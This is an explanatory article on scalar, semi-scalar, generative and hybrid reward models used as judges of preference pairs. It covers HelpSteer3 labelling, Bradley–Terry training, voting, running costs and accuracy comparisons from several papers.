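# Scalar and generative reward models as judges of preference pairs, and their accuracy when quality gaps are small

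## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to judge a preference pair?

A reward model takes a prompt (the question or instruction given to an AI system) and the system's output, and judges how good the output is. Developers of large language models, the text-writing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on reward models because human reviewers could not grade every answer that a training run produces. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) formally defines a reward model as a function that maps a prompt and a response to a real number, with preferable responses to the same prompt getting higher numbers. This definition fits reward models that output only a number, but others write a critique before giving a number, or write a judgement that contains the verdict.

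A reward model acts as a judge when it is used to decide which of two outputs is better. Developers train and test judges on preference pairs, which consist of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the better one. The task is easy when one output is plainly worse and gets harder as the two get closer in quality.

### Why developers train models to assess outputs

A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run code against tests, but many requests have no such check. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems were passable, and neither was wrong in the way that misnaming the president of the United States is wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *HelpSteer3-Preference* about a request for an engaging story, which depends on creativity,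 pace and plot, none of which a program can verify.

People can read two stories and pick the more engaging one, even though nobody can write down a formula for "engaging". Lambert argues that both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. So developers collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, which then predicts how people would compare outputs they have never read. The labels are relative, so the winner of a pair may still be a poor answer, and both outputs may be correct.

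Developers use the verdicts in three main ways. The first is to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The second is to select answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to one prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged, but every extra answer takes more computation, and the gains shrink as N grows. The third is to evaluate whole systems. Lambert reproduces the instructions from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, in which a language model reads a user's question and the answers of two assistants, explains its comparison, and names a winner or a tie. The instructions also tell it to disregard the length of the answers, their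 order and the names of the assistants, which suggests that these can bias such a judge.

### How raters label a pair

HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset NVIDIA released in March 2025, is a well-documented example of how annotators' opinions become labels. Wang and colleagues took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 language models, using two different models for each prompt. Three to five annotators then independently compared each pair of responses, chose a score on a six-point scale and wrote a sentence or two of justification. The negative scores are −3 ("Response 1 is much better than Response 2"), −2 ("better") and −1 ("slightly better"), and the positive scores express the same strengths in favour of Response 2. The scale has no midpoint, so annotators could not call two responses equal, but they could separately mark pairs in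 which neither response was valid.

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to compare answers on science and engineering, and work experience as software engineers to compare code. The guidelines also shaped which answer counted as better. For code, annotators had to consider whether the program had enough comments and followed an established style, in addition to its other qualities.

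Wang and colleagues then filtered the results. They dropped every pair for which even one annotator had chosen "Neither response is valid". For each remaining pair they kept the three annotations that agreed most with one another, and excluded the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points. The average of the three, rounded to the nearest whole number, became the pair's overall preference. Here is what the rules do to four invented sets of annotations:

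| Three closest annotations | Largest difference | Average | Overall preference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +3 | 1 | 2.33 | +2 | released and used for training |
| +1, +1, +2 | 1 | 1.33 | +1 | released and used for training |
| −1, +1, +1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0 | released, not used for training |
| −1, +1, +2 | 3 | none | none | excluded |

The third row matters most for close pairs. Votes of −1 and +1 differ by exactly 2 points, so a pair with that split passes the filter, but any wider split over the winner exceeds the limit. If the three retained annotators disagree about the winner, all three must therefore have voted "slightly better" for one response or the other, and their average rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues released these pairs but did not train reward models on them. In every pair they did train on, the three retained annotators agree on the winner, though a fourth or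 fifth annotator whose vote the filter removed may have disagreed.

The released dataset holds 40,476 pairs. According to NVIDIA's catalogue page, each comes with the overall preference and up to three individual preferences with the annotators' reasons, so other researchers can see how divided the vote was. Wang and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). This figure is less reassuring for close pairs. They credit it partly to the filtering, which had already removed outlying votes and badly divided pairs. The weighting also counts a clash between −3 and +3 much more heavily than one between −1 and +1, so annotators could often disagree about which of two similar responses was better without lowering the figure much.

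### The quality gap and the rating difference

The quality gap is the true difference in quality between two outputs. Nobody observes it directly, and the overall preference is an estimate of it. The rating difference is either the strength of preference that raters state, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, or the difference between the ratings they give to each output separately. If a rater gives one answer 5 out of 5 and another 2, the rating difference is 3. A close pair is a preference pair with a small rating difference.

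A small rating difference usually indicates a small quality gap, but ratings also depend on the raters' habits. In the HelpSteer3-Preference data, the general, science and code pairs cluster around −2 and +2, whereas the multilingual pairs cluster around 0. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the first three subsets, and Translated supplied those for the multilingual one. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI's annotators may have learned to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses were closer in quality. If the first explanation is right, Scale AI's annotators would give a 2 to the same quality gap that Translated's annotators would give a 1.

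Raters can also pick the wrong winner. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) assume that the chance of a correct label rises with the quality gap, from as low as 50% when the two outputs are almost equally good towards 100% as the gap widens. This is plausible, but they take it from psychology research and do not measure it for language model outputs. Some pairs have no correct label. For example, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A sound reward model should score the two about the same, and both well above a wrong answer.

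### From labels to scores

To get from labels to numbers, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons and which also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, and that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$,

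$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. If a reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 1.5, the difference is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the model implies a 62% chance that a rater prefers the first answer. Scores of 12.0 and 11.5 imply the same 62%, because adding a constant to every score leaves the difference unchanged. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of about 2.2 gives 90%.

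Training adjusts the reward model so that the labels in the data become as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred output $y_c$ and rejected output $y_r$, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the rater preferred the answer with the score of 2.0, and 0.97 if the rater preferred the other. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to the probability that the model assigned to the outcome that did not happen. That probability is 0.38 when the 62% prediction is right, and it falls to about 0.05 once the preferred output leads by 3 points. The loss depends only on which output won and on the current scores, so a pair in which raters called one output "much better" counts the same as a pair in which they called it "slightly better". Lambert describes keeping only the winner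 and loser as the most common practice, even where raters stated how strong their preference was.

The Bradley–Terry assumption can fail. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is shorter. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that in such cases, minimizing the loss leads to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences, with more weight on pairs that appear more often in the data.

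Another difficulty is that each output in a reward model's training data is typically compared with another only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot rankings, one of which used more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. With so few comparisons, an output's score depends on what the reward model has learned from similar text, and the model must also score outputs that no rater has compared. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need exact probabilities anyway, because uses such as best-of-N sampling only require it to put outputs in the right order.

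### Measuring and using a judge's verdicts

Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure of a judge, is the share of preference pairs on which the judge agrees with the label. Guessing gives 50%. Some benchmarks use larger sets. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25% and the scores are not directly comparable with pairwise accuracy. Accuracy ignores margins, so a judge that scores the preferred answer 2.0 and the other 1.5 gets the same credit as one that scores them 9 and −4. The labels can also be wrong. If a quarter of the labels in a set of close pairs favor the worse output, a judge that always picks the better output would score only 75%.

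A judge can score each output separately and prefer the one with the higher score, which is called pointwise judging, or it can see both outputs together and compare them, which is called pairwise judging. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on an NVIDIA language model, describes a pairwise judge whose training data included HelpSteer3. Given a conversation and two candidate responses, the judge reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and then ranks them. NVIDIA's researchers applied it to every pair of answers that the language model had sampled for a prompt. Comparing every pair quickly takes a lot of compute, since 16 answers make 120 pairs but need only 16 pointwise scores. Pointwise scores also always give a consistent order, whereas separate pairwise verdicts can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

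GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average of its group. The language model in training writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and each answer $i$ receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

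Here "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's scores vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The group average replaces the value model, a second large network that the older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains to estimate the expected reward. For scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores a tenth of that size, from 0.20 down to 0.05, give the same advantages, so a group of nearly equal answers can drive updates as strong as those from a group with wide differences. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator. *OR Else* (2026) explains that this prevents division by a standard deviation at or near zero. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division. Developers also train judges with GRPO. For the judge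 in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA model report, each group consisted of eight sampled judgements.

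## How do scalar, semi-scalar and generative models reach a verdict?

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a pair of chatbot responses to two reward models that they had built from the same language model. The prompt came from a student preparing for a behavioral neuroscience exam, who wanted a review of the core material explained through analogies or metaphors. Both responses compare the brain to a city. Response 1 runs through ten topics, while Response 2 covers seven at more length and is labeled as better. The scalar reward model scored Response 1 at 0.4665 and Response 2 at 0.3209, so it picked the wrong one. DeepSeek-GRM, the generative reward model, wrote a list of criteria and a short comparison, then correctly scored Response 2 higher, by 9 to 8. The pair makes the steps easy to follow, but it was chosen to show DeepSeek-GRM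 at its best, so it isn't evidence of which kind of model is more accurate.

Liu and colleagues sort reward models by their output. A scalar model outputs a number, a semi-scalar model outputs a critique and a number, and a generative model outputs only text, from which a program extracts the scores or the winner. Any of the three can judge pointwise or pairwise.

### Scalar models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through many layers of computation. At each token the layers produce a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which carries information about the text up to that point. A final layer, the language modelling head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every token that could come next. To make a scalar reward model, as *R1-Reward* (2025) describes, developers take this head off and put a linear reward head in its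 place. The new head multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $h$ the hidden state (usually the one at the last token) and $w$ the weights. Some developers use a small neural network instead of a single linear layer. Either way, the head starts with random weights, while the layers below it start with the language model's trained weights.

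For the neuroscience pair, the model scores the prompt with Response 1 at 0.4665 and then, separately, the prompt with Response 2 at 0.3209. A program compares the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference of 0.1456 implies a 54% chance that a rater prefers Response 1, so the model slightly favored the wrong response.

Training with the Bradley–Terry loss updates both the head and the layers below it. The loss does not use the reasons that HelpSteer3-Preference annotators wrote for their choices, and *R1-Reward* lists unused written feedback among the main limitations of scalar models.

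A scalar model can also judge pairwise. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that reads both responses together and outputs one number, whose sign shows which response wins. On the paper's own data, this version was about as accurate as the pointwise one.

A scalar model gives the same score each time it runs on the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, because its calculation involves no chance. A language model generating text usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same prompt produce different text. Voting across runs relies on this variation, so it doesn't help a scalar model.

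### CLoud: a critique, then a score

A scalar model has to do all its reasoning about a response in a single pass through its layers. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) suspected that this held scalar models back. Their semi-scalar models, called CLoud, keep the language modelling head and add a reward head. Given the neuroscience pair, a CLoud model would read the prompt and Response 1 and write a critique. It would then process all three together, and the reward head would output a score. The model would repeat this for Response 2 without seeing Response 1 or its critique, and the response with the higher score would win.

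CLoud training needs critiques as well as labels. Ankner and colleagues would ideally have used human critiques, but took them from a much larger language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which also labelled the pairs. They first trained the smaller model to imitate these critiques. Next, this model wrote its own critiques of all the training responses, which replaced the borrowed ones. Finally they added the reward head and trained everything together on the loss

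$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLoud}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the scores, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ measures how improbable the model finds the critiques, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The second term keeps the model from forgetting how to write critiques while it learns to score.

In use, the reward head works only from the model's own critiques, which may be clumsier than those of a model many times larger. When Ankner and colleagues skipped the replacement step and trained the head on the borrowed critiques, accuracy dropped, and so did the quality of the answers CLoud selected in best-of-N sampling.

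Since CLoud writes a different critique on each run, its score can vary too. To vote, the model samples $N$ critiques $c_1,\dots,c_N$ of the same response and averages the scores:

$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y,c_i)$$

The benefit is small. Ankner and colleagues report gains on reasoning tasks of at most 0.70 percentage points for their smaller model and 0.49 for the larger. Liu and colleagues built their own version of CLoud and gained 0.3 points from eight samples. They attribute this to the scores hardly moving even when the critiques changed a lot. However, they trained the reward head on a separate copy of the language model, so their version may not behave exactly like the original.

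### Verdicts from word probabilities and from written judgements

A generative judge needs no reward head. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Mahan, Phung and colleagues show a language model the prompt and both responses and ask which is better, A or B. In the simplest version, the model writes nothing. A program compares the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, and the larger one wins. If A has a probability of 0.48 and B has 0.40, with the rest spread over other tokens, A wins with about 55% of their combined probability. Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with the label as the token to predict. The method also works on one response at a time. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes a judge that is asked "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Liu and colleagues count such judges as semi-scalar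 because the verdict is a number, but here these judges count as generative because the number comes from the model's word probabilities and not from a separate layer.

In the other version, the judge writes out its reasoning before it names a winner. In one example from Mahan and colleagues, the user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark", and answer B mentions sharks, whales and dolphins. Their trained judge wrote that B was more detailed but named three species when the user had asked for two. It ended with its verdict, the letter A in double brackets, so that a program could find it. A language model without this training praised B for its more comprehensive list.

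Preference data rarely include example judgements to imitate, so developers have the judge generate its own. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgements of each training pair, each with a rationale and a field naming the better answer, and checked the field against the label. They then matched correct judgements with incorrect ones and trained the judge with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes one text more probable relative to another. If all eight judgements named the same winner, there was nothing to match, so they also told the model to write one judgement in favor of each answer. Training the judge only to imitate correct judgements worked less well. They argue that "answer 1 has logical errors, so the better answer is 2" can be correct for one pair and the same sentence with the numbers swapped correct for another, so a model trained by imitation may pick up the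 phrasing without learning to check the answers.

This kind of training rewards the verdict without checking the reasons, so a judgement that picks the right winner because of an imaginary error counts as correct. *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses human critiques to help train generative judges, treats the reasons separately from the verdict. One of its prompts tells a language model to split a judge's critique into individual evaluative claims for later matching, and not to infer a reason from the final choice of A or B.

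Verdicts that name a winner can be combined by majority vote, as Mahan and colleagues did with 32 judgements per pair. Liu and colleagues point out a drawback when responses are similar. Each vote must name a winner but doesn't show how much better it is, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. They recovered some of this information by weighting each vote by the probability of its verdict token, which raised the gain from eight votes from 0.6 to 1.1 points.

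### DeepSeek-GRM: written principles and scores

DeepSeek-GRM writes a score for each response, so its verdict includes how strongly it favors one over the other. It reads the prompt and all the responses together, then writes a set of principles for judging the request, a critique of each response, and a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each. For the neuroscience pair, it gave a weight of 30% each to the depth of the analogies and the coverage of the core information, and 20% each to clarity and engagement. It described both responses as comprehensive and clear and the analogies in Response 2 as better, then wrote "8, 9". The weights are part of the text and aren't used in any separate calculation, so they can affect the scores only because the model writes the scores after them.

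Liu and colleagues call this pointwise because each response gets its own score. But the model compares the responses before it scores them, and other researchers class it as pairwise.

In a small experiment, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write its own principles before scoring, which made almost no difference to its accuracy. Accuracy rose when they kept only the principles that had led to scores agreeing with the label. Good principles therefore helped, but GPT-4o did not reliably write them, so Liu and colleagues set out to train a model that would.

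Training has two stages. In the first, an existing language model judges each training example three times. Liu and colleagues discard the judgements that pick the wrong response, and drop the example if all three are right, because the new judge would learn little from such an easy example. They also collect some judgements from a model that has been told which response is best, although this model sometimes gives its conclusion without any analysis. They then train the new judge to imitate the remaining judgements.

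The second stage uses GRPO, with four sampled judgements per group. If the label says that response $j$ is best and $S_i$ is the score that the judge wrote for response $i$, the judgement earns

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_j > S_i \text{ for every other response } i,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a single response with a known right answer, the judgement earns +1 if the score matches the correct one. For a pair, scores of 9 and 8 earn as much as scores of 10 and 1, provided the right response scores higher. A tie earns −1, the same as picking the wrong response, so the reward discourages equal scores even when two responses are equally good. The raters' strength of preference doesn't affect the reward.

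If three of the four judgements are right, the rewards are +1, +1, +1 and −1, and the advantages are about 0.58 for each right judgement and −1.73 for the wrong one. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that pair. Liu and colleagues add a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model. With a weaker penalty, the judge tended to collapse on some types of prompt.

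### How voting makes a ten-point scale finer

DeepSeek-GRM votes by judging the same responses $k$ times and adding up each response's scores. One judgement allows only 10 possible scores. Three judgements allow 28 possible totals, from 3 to 30, and 32 judgements allow 289.

Liu and colleagues show this with two JavaScript programs for the same number sequence. The programs are nearly identical, but Response 1 adds an extra term in one formula, so it returns 11 where the task says the answer is 8. These were the three judgements:

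| Judgement | Response shown first | Score for Response 1 | Score for Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Response 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | Response 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | Response 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | | 20 | 27 |

The first judgement marked both programs as wrong, though only one was, and ended in a tie. The other two found the real error, and the total gives the right winner. The responses are shuffled to stop position bias from pushing every vote the same way. But both decisive judgements here came when Response 2 was shown first, so the order may have helped as much as the extra votes.

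The added levels come entirely from disagreement between judgements. A judge that wrote "8, 8" every time would still have a tie after 32 votes. Some of the disagreement is just noise. Across their benchmarks, Liu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 67.9% for one sampled judgement, 70.6% for eight votes and 71.0% for 32. But one judgement written without randomness, by always taking the most probable next token, reached 69.9%. Most of the gain from eight votes therefore recovers accuracy lost to random sampling.

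Liu and colleagues improved voting by filtering the votes. They trained a scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement by DeepSeek-GRM was correct, and by default they counted only the highest-scoring half of the judgements. For the JavaScript pair, the meta reward model scored the tied judgement −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7.

### IRPM: learning to score one response at a time from labels on pairs

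DeepSeek-GRM can compare responses before scoring them, but the judge in *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sees only the prompt and one response. It writes a critique, then gives a score from 0.0 to 10.0. Preference data don't contain the right score for any single response, but *IRPM* shows how to train the judge from labels on pairs alone. In one example, a response to a physics question multiplies the speed of light by a frequency when it should divide. The judge identifies the mistake, notes that the response begins with option B and ends with option A, and gives it a score of 2.0.

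For each training pair, the judge writes four critiques and scores for the preferred response and, separately, four for the rejected one. A score for the preferred response earns +1 if it is above the average score of the rejected response, and −1 if not. A score for the rejected response earns +1 if it is below the average of the preferred response, and −1 if not. Here is how this works for invented scores:

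| Response | Four sampled scores | Average of the other response | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 7.0, 7.5, 8.0, 6.0 | 6.5 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Rejected | 6.5, 7.5, 6.0, 6.0 | 7.125 | +1, −1, +1, +1 |

GRPO then makes the critiques that led to the harsh 6.0 and the generous 7.5 less likely, and the others more likely. It computes advantages within each row, so the judge learns which of its critiques of a response fits the label best. Song and colleagues can also require a score to beat the other average by a margin that grows with how strongly the raters preferred one response.

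The method extends the Bradley–Terry model to scores that vary from run to run. The probability that the preferred response wins becomes the average of $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$ over the scores $s^c$ and $s^r$ that the judge might give the preferred and rejected responses. Song and colleagues also tried using this probability directly as the reward, but training collapsed. The reward kept growing as the two sets of scores moved apart, even after the preferred response scored higher, so the judge drifted towards extreme scores. Comparing each score with an average avoids this, because the reward stops growing once the score is on the right side of the average.

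IRPM often produces ties. Song and colleagues counted how many benchmark pairs received exactly equal scores from their largest judge, first with one score per response and then with the average of two or eight:

| Scores per response | Average | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8.2% | 11.3% | 10.4% | 9.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
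| Two, averaged | 2.3% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Eight, averaged | 0.47% | 0.89% | 0.73% | 0.3% | 0.28% | 0.13% |

A scale from 0.0 to 10.0 in steps of 0.1 has 101 levels, so a tie rate of 8.2% suggests that the judge uses only a few of them. Ties are most common on PPE Preference, which consists of votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site.

Song and colleagues give a tie half credit, the expected score from a coin toss. Breaking a tie correctly therefore adds half a pair to the score, and removing nearly all the ties could raise accuracy by about 3.9 points at most. Eight votes raised it by 4.2 points, so voting must also have corrected some wrong verdicts.

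They also tested whether the critiques match the scores by having GPT-5 read 2,000 critiques without their scores and guess the scores. The guesses correlated strongly with the originals (0.89, where 1 is a perfect match), so a reader can tell roughly what the judge will decide from the critique. The test doesn't establish that the stated reasons produced the score, since a judge could settle on a low score early and then write a critique to fit.

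### Running costs

A pointwise scalar model needs one pass per response. Generative and semi-scalar models that write critiques also generate hundreds of tokens one after another, and pairwise judges must do this for many pairs. Song and colleagues timed three reward models built from the same 32-billion-parameter language model. RM-R1 is a pairwise generative judge by another team.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training a language model with it | Judging time per training step |
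|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (Bradley–Terry) | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM (pointwise, generative) | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise, generative) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

The two training times add up to 59 hours for the scalar model, 129 for IRPM and 168 for RM-R1. IRPM takes longest to train because it writes critiques for both responses in every pair, but after it has been used to train one language model, its total time is already lower than RM-R1's. With voting, the model writes a separate judgement for each vote. Liu and colleagues note that these judgements can run in parallel, so eight votes need not take much longer than one, though they still use about eight times the computation.

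### Hybrids

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentRM, which combines a generative judge with a scalar one. A language model reads the prompt and all the responses, writes its own criteria, evaluates each response and gives it a written score from 0.0 to 10.0. This step resembles DeepSeek-GRM. A second model, a copy of the first with a scalar head, then reads the whole text. For each response, it takes the hidden state at the token just before the written score and turns it into a number, and these numbers decide the ranking. A response's written score doesn't affect its number, because the hidden state covers only the text before that score.

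The two models train together. The writer produces eight evaluations of each prompt's responses, and the scalar model learns to use them to rank the responses correctly. The reward for each evaluation is the log-probability that the scalar model assigns to the correct ranking given that evaluation. The writer therefore learns to produce text that helps the scalar model, whether or not the writer's own scores are right. For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a second hybrid in which the writer was rewarded when its written scores ranked the responses correctly.

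LatentRM's scalar head often ranked the responses correctly when the written scores ranked them wrongly, and it did so much more often than the other hybrid's head. This evidence comes from one training run of a small model, tested on data similar to its training data. If the result holds up, the text may mislead readers about the verdict, because it may give Response 1 the higher score while the scalar head picks Response 2.

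Hybrids like this make the three kinds of reward model look like points on a range. A developer makes two separate choices: whether the model writes an analysis first, and whether the verdict comes from a numerical layer, from word probabilities or from written text. Researchers have tried all six combinations. Song and colleagues even trained a version of IRPM that writes a score with no critique, which was somewhat less accurate than the full version. The choices determine what a judge can express about a pair:

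| Kind of judge | Fine score differences | Ties | Reasons | Uncertainty across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | yes, any number | almost never exact | none | none, every run gives the same score |
| Semi-scalar (CLoud) | yes, any number | almost never exact | a critique of each response | little, as scores barely vary |
| Generative, word probabilities only | yes, as a probability | almost never exact | none | none, every run gives the same probabilities |
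| Generative, written winner | no | only if the instructions allow them | a written comparison | yes, as a split vote |
| Generative, written scores (DeepSeek-GRM, IRPM) | in steps, finer after voting | yes, fewer after voting | a critique of each response | yes, as a spread of scores |
| Hybrid (LatentRM) | yes, any number | almost never exact | an evaluation that may contradict the verdict | possible, as each run writes a new evaluation |

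The size of a scalar model's score difference still indicates how uncertain its verdict is, as with the 54% for the neuroscience responses. That figure estimates how often raters would prefer Response 1. A vote of 17 to 15 among 32 written judgements instead measures how consistently the judge reaches the same verdict, and a judge with a fixed bias can reach the same wrong verdict every time.

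## Which kind of model ranks outputs more accurately?

No kind of reward model is the most accurate on every task. In published comparisons, scalar models often do better on pairs that resemble their training data, and generative models often do better on unfamiliar ones. On mathematics and code, a generative judge's accuracy depends heavily on how well the language model it was built from can reason. Two judges of the same kind can differ in accuracy by more than the average gap between kinds.

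Most published scalar and generative judges also differ in base model, size and training data, and any of these could explain a difference in accuracy. The clearest evidence comes from teams that built several kinds of judge from one base model and trained them on the same pairs.

### Five judges from one base model

Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek built five judges from Gemma-2-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. Two were scalar, one pointwise and one pairwise. The others were their version of CLoud, a generative judge that names a winner, and DeepSeek-GRM. They tested all five on four benchmarks. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and PPE Preference consists of chatbot users' votes. PPE Correctness pairs right and wrong answers to problems with checkable solutions. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and some of its questions ask for the best of several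 responses. The figures are percentages of correct choices, and the first five rows use a single judgement without random sampling:

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, pointwise | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Scalar, pairwise | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| Semi-scalar (CLoud) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
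| Generative, names a winner | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best half of 32 votes | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The first five averages lie within 2.1 points of each other, but the models differ widely on individual benchmarks. The pointwise scalar model scored 6.9 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM on PPE Correctness and 11.1 points lower on RMB.

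The RMB gap comes entirely from harmlessness pairs, on which the scalar model scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing, and DeepSeek-GRM scored 76.1%. On helpfulness pairs the scalar model was slightly ahead, with 83.0% against 80.5%. The widest gap on PPE Correctness was in programming problems, where DeepSeek-GRM scored 50.1%, about the same as guessing, and the scalar model scored 68.8%. When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct answers to refer to, its accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 59.8% to 91.6%, so it could compare a response with a known solution but often couldn't work out the solution itself.

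The five judges had the same base model, but their training differed somewhat. The generative ones also learned from about 1.07 million general instruction examples and from judgements written by DeepSeek-V2.5, a much larger model. The scalar models learned from the preference pairs of the reinforcement learning stage. Without the instruction examples, the first-stage version of DeepSeek-GRM dropped from 68.8% to 63.3%. Some of the scalar models' weakness on harmlessness may therefore come from their training rather than from being scalar.

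The RewardBench totals for the two scalar models also need caution. In the paper's appendix, the pointwise model's category scores average 87.1% and the pairwise model's average 81.7%, the reverse of the totals in the main results. Liu and colleagues probably swapped the figures in one of the two places. If the error is in the main results, the pointwise scalar model averages 70.0% over the four benchmarks, about the same as DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9%.

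That leaves voting as DeepSeek-GRM's clearest advantage, since CLoud and the generative judge that names a winner gained much less from it. Filtering the votes with the meta reward model raised DeepSeek-GRM's gain from 2.7 to 4.1 points with eight votes, and from 3.1 to 4.9 with 32. But the meta reward model is a scalar model, so the best result in the table comes from combining the two kinds. The results became more like a scalar model's when Liu and colleagues relied more on this filter by having it choose just one of the 32 judgements. Accuracy on PPE Correctness was then 65.2%, compared with 60.4% for plain voting, while accuracy on RMB fell from 69.7% to 65.2%.

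CLoud's published scores fall between those of the pointwise scalar model and DeepSeek-GRM on all four benchmarks. This is weak evidence about semi-scalar models because it covers only one, which a team with a rival method re-implemented. CLoud's training critiques also had not gone through the correctness check used on DeepSeek-GRM's training judgements.

### The same pairs and almost the same loss

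*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) kept more of the training the same by using the same 400,000 pairs to train a scalar and a generative judge, with each of two base models. The pairs came from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. The generative judge uses only the probabilities of "A" and "B", so the experiment doesn't test written reasoning. One test set came from Unified-Feedback, and the other two, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment (which covers harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty), came from other sources.

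| Base model | Judge | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | generative | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |

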